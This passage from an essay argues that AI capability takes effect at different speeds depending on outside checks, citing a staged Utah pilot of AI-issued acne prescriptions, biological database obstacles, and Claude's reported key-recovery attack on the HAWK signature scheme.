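The company built its own laboratory for this research, which suggests that it doesn't expect thinking alone to be enough. Even searching through data involves obstacles that intellectual ability doesn't remove. In a discussion of biological databases, Anthropic compares an AI agent to a powerful car in an Italian hill town with narrow streets and sharp turns. An agent can easily mistake a partial genome for a complete one because of how people have labelled the records. Pinker had compared general intelligence to horsepower, but in this case the streets are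 the obstacle, so better-organised databases might help an agent more than greater intelligence would.

### Permission in stages

In Utah, an AI system already knows enough to do a useful job, and the law limits how soon it may do that job alone. Nolla Health runs a pilot in which its system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

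ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which doctors supervise an AI system less closely at each stage. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions every day. After that, a doctor checks only a sample once a week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

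Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. This is encouraging for a first test, but the figure comes from the company, and clinicians can also agree with a mistake. The stages are meant to provide better evidence, but it accumulates slowly. If none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at the 95 percent confidence level. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients with no serious harm.

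A smarter model would need just as many patients to show the same thing. It might cause less harm, but nobody could confirm this without waiting for the results. More computing power wouldn't help either, because one acne prescription takes very little of it. The pilot would move faster with more patients, or if regulators accepted weaker evidence, which might be reasonable for an acne cream but not for chemotherapy.

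The system also faces legal questions that evidence from patients cannot answer. Utah can suspend its own rules for an experiment, but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether anyone but a licensed human may prescribe at all. A court could decide against Nolla however well its system works.

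### Why some effects are fast

HAWK's designers could withdraw it within a day because they needed no one's permission and nobody depended on it yet. They could also trust the attack, since anyone with a suitable computer could test it. Nolla has to wait for patients, doctors and possibly judges, and Anthropic's biologists have to wait for cells. How quickly an idea takes effect seems to depend less on how brilliant it is than on how many other people have to check it, pay for it or agree to it. The Navier–Stokes proof was the most brilliant of these results and has changed the least outside mathematics.

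Claude's success with HAWK was in breaking something, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw. A medicine, by contrast, has to be safe for nearly everyone who takes it, and a water system has to satisfy a whole city. If this is typical, intellectual ability will often take effect fastest where it can do damage, especially in software, where an idea can be used without materials or permission.

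Claude's attack recovers a key for the smallest version of HAWK in an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a single large server. The designers intended that version only as a target for researchers. If banks had been using it, a thief with the same idea could have begun forging signatures within hours, while the banks would have needed months or years to replace it everywhere.
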